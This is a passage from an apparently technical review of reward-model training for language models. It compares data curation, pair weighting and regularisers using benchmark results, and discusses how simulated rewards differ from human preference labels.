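The second stage was automated. It kept pairs whose labels matched the best reward model so far, and language models judged the rest again. A reward model trained only on human-verified pairs provided a further check. Filtering like this could preserve the filter's own mistakes, so Liu and colleagues had people review a sample. The reviewers agreed with 86 per cent of the labels the filter had kept and 92 per cent of those it had reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71 and 60 per cent.

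An experiment on an early version of the dataset tracked average benchmark scores over the eight rounds:

| Data | Start | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated pairs | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The uncurated data grew in every round but improved the score by only 2.2 points. Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs left the reward model no better than the one it had started from, so a shortage of data was not the problem. Training on the best single public dataset gave an average of 69.4 on seven benchmarks, while training on all the public datasets combined gave 68.9.

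Curation changes both the labels and the selection of pairs, but another comparison mostly isolates the effect of the labels. The score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 with labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when annotators had guidelines written for each pair, and to 74.2 when they had the full protocol and outside tools. Before this annotation, the three groups of pairs had produced scores within 0.6 points of one another, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that.

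Model size also limited scores, even with better data. On the final data, the average score rose from 70.9 for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 79.3 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

The improvement carried over to policies. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama policy and a Qwen policy with the new 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, and again with an earlier Skywork model of the same size. Averaged over four chat benchmarks, the Llama policy scored 40.9 with the new reward model and 31.6 with the old one, which was below the 33.2 it scored before reinforcement learning. The Qwen policy scored 52.3 with the new reward model and 45.9 with the old one. The comparison may favor the new reward model, because the training prompts came from the same pool as its preference data. Liu and colleagues also don't report KL distances or variation between seeds for these runs.

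The gains were much smaller on a different kind of preference. On the RMGAP benchmark, where each prompt calls for a particular style, Zhou and Li found that the new Llama reward model ranked 68.0 per cent of pairs correctly, up 3.3 points from its predecessor's 64.7 per cent. By comparison, the average on the seven benchmarks had risen by 15.7 points.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* covers only the standard-loss row of the two-by-two design. It shows that data was a limit, but a new loss might have improved the results further. Liu and colleagues note that several reward models with modified losses scored below the original Skywork model built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma base. But different teams trained those models with their own data and tuning, and Liu and colleagues caution against generalising from one model series.

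### Where data ends and the objective begins

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) kept the Bradley-Terry loss but learned how much weight to give each pair. They trained a small reward model on 155,577 human comparisons of chatbot answers, and wanted it to do well on mathematics, science and coding. Their method calculates how a slight change in each pair's weight would affect the finished model's loss on 6,796 high-quality pairs from those subjects, then adjusts the weights and continues training.

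On another 6,796 pairs, the weighting cut the loss by 15 per cent, to 0.578. The unweighted model's loss must therefore have been about 0.68, barely better than the 0.693 from giving every response a 50 per cent chance. The best method that discarded unhelpful pairs reached 0.619. Some of the improvement comes from the extra high-quality pairs, whose labels influence the model through the weights.

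This weighting could count as either better data or a new objective. Giving a pair a weight of 3 has the same effect on the total loss as including it three times, so a developer could get the same result by collecting a different mixture of pairs, which is a good reason to call it a data effect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* presents its strength weighting as a change to the loss, but by the same reasoning it changed the mixture of the data. But Driss and colleagues can also choose the weights to improve some other measure, such as how well the reward model ranks whole chatbots. That measure is then a new objective, although each training step still uses the old one.

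### What the earlier experiments varied

Most of the experiments in earlier sections changed either the data or the loss.

| Experiment | Varied | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Share of flipped labels | Base model, response pairs, loss |
| Razin and colleagues | Share of pairs from the policy | Loss |
| McKinney and colleagues, practice time | Training time of the first policy | Number of comparisons, loss |
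| McKinney and colleagues, ensembles | Number of reward models averaged | Number of comparisons, loss |
| Hong and colleagues | Sum-to-zero regularisation | Base model, preference pairs |

The first three show that changing the data can change the outcome even when the loss stays the same. Ensembles are harder to classify because averaging several models removes some of the random errors that more data would also remove.

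A few studies at least partly crossed the training data with the objective. *HelpSteer2-Preference* tested every combination except the new losses on pairs derived from ratings, and found that the labels mattered far more than the loss. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) trained three kinds of reward model on each of six 30,000-example mixtures of Anthropic's preference comparisons. One kind added an adversarial loss, but the architecture also differed between models, so only some of the contrasts between them could isolate the objective.

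### When a regulariser's gain counts

If a regulariser lowers regret on one dataset, it may be correcting a lasting fault in the objective, or it may only be making up for missing data by ruling out extreme scores that a few more comparisons would have ruled out anyway. Either would produce the same gain on a small dataset. As the dataset grows, the gain should persist if the objective is at fault and shrink if the problem was missing data.

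The gain from Yang and colleagues' text loss shrank with more data. The loss added about three times as much RewardBench accuracy with 40,000 preference pairs as with 400,000, so part of its benefit was making up for limited data. Results at two dataset sizes can't show whether the rest would disappear with 4 million pairs, and RewardBench accuracy doesn't measure regret.

A useful way to measure such gains is by the number of training pairs they save. If a regularised model trained on 100,000 pairs has the same regret as an ordinary one trained on 180,000, the regulariser saves 80,000 pairs at that level of regret. This can be valuable to a developer who pays for every label, even if both methods would eventually reach the same regret.

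The experimenter has to retune the penalty's strength, λ, for each dataset size. Suppose unlimited annotators compare the two replies to the panicking user and 84 per cent choose the warm one. The correct margin is 1.66, but the squared-score penalty with λ = 0.1 gives a margin of 1.03, which predicts that only 74 per cent will choose it. Leaving λ unchanged would therefore make the regulariser look harmful on large datasets because it was too strong. If the best λ shrinks towards zero as pairs accumulate, the penalty was compensating for a lack of data. If a positive λ still lowers regret as the dataset grows, the objective is more likely to be the bottleneck.

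The preference data has to grow in coverage as well as quantity. Otherwise a regulariser could keep its advantage even with a million pairs from one narrow source, because none of them would resemble the text the policy later generates.

### What a stand-in reward leaves out

These tests all give the clearest results when a program or another model supplies the true reward, but human labels differ from that stand-in in ways that matter for the diagnosis. Zhao lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values as influences on real labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds time pressure and cultural context, and notes that annotators may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

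A stand-in has none of these faults unless the experimenter adds them. It is often a reward model itself, which gives each response one consistent score, so its judgements may be unusually easy for a second reward model of the same form to learn. If regret then vanishes under the standard loss, the experiment has shown that the loss works when preferences come from a single function, but not that human preferences do.

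Experimenters can make the labels more realistic by adding one fault at a time, such as a bias towards length or an error rate that grows as a simulated annotator tires. Disagreement about values is harder to simulate. If half the annotators want brevity and half want detail, there is no single true reward, so the experimenter has to decide how to combine the two preferences before calculating regret. The protocol that made the Skywork labels more consistent faces the same problem, since Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences.

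The two-by-two design still works with real people if votes replace regret as the measure. People who took no part in the original labelling can compare responses from the four policies without knowing which policy wrote which response. Their votes would show whether the new loss or the new data improved the policy more, but not how far the best of the four is from the best possible policy. The voters may also share the annotators' biases. A policy that has learned to sound confident could win their votes with wrong answers, so some test questions should have checkable answers.
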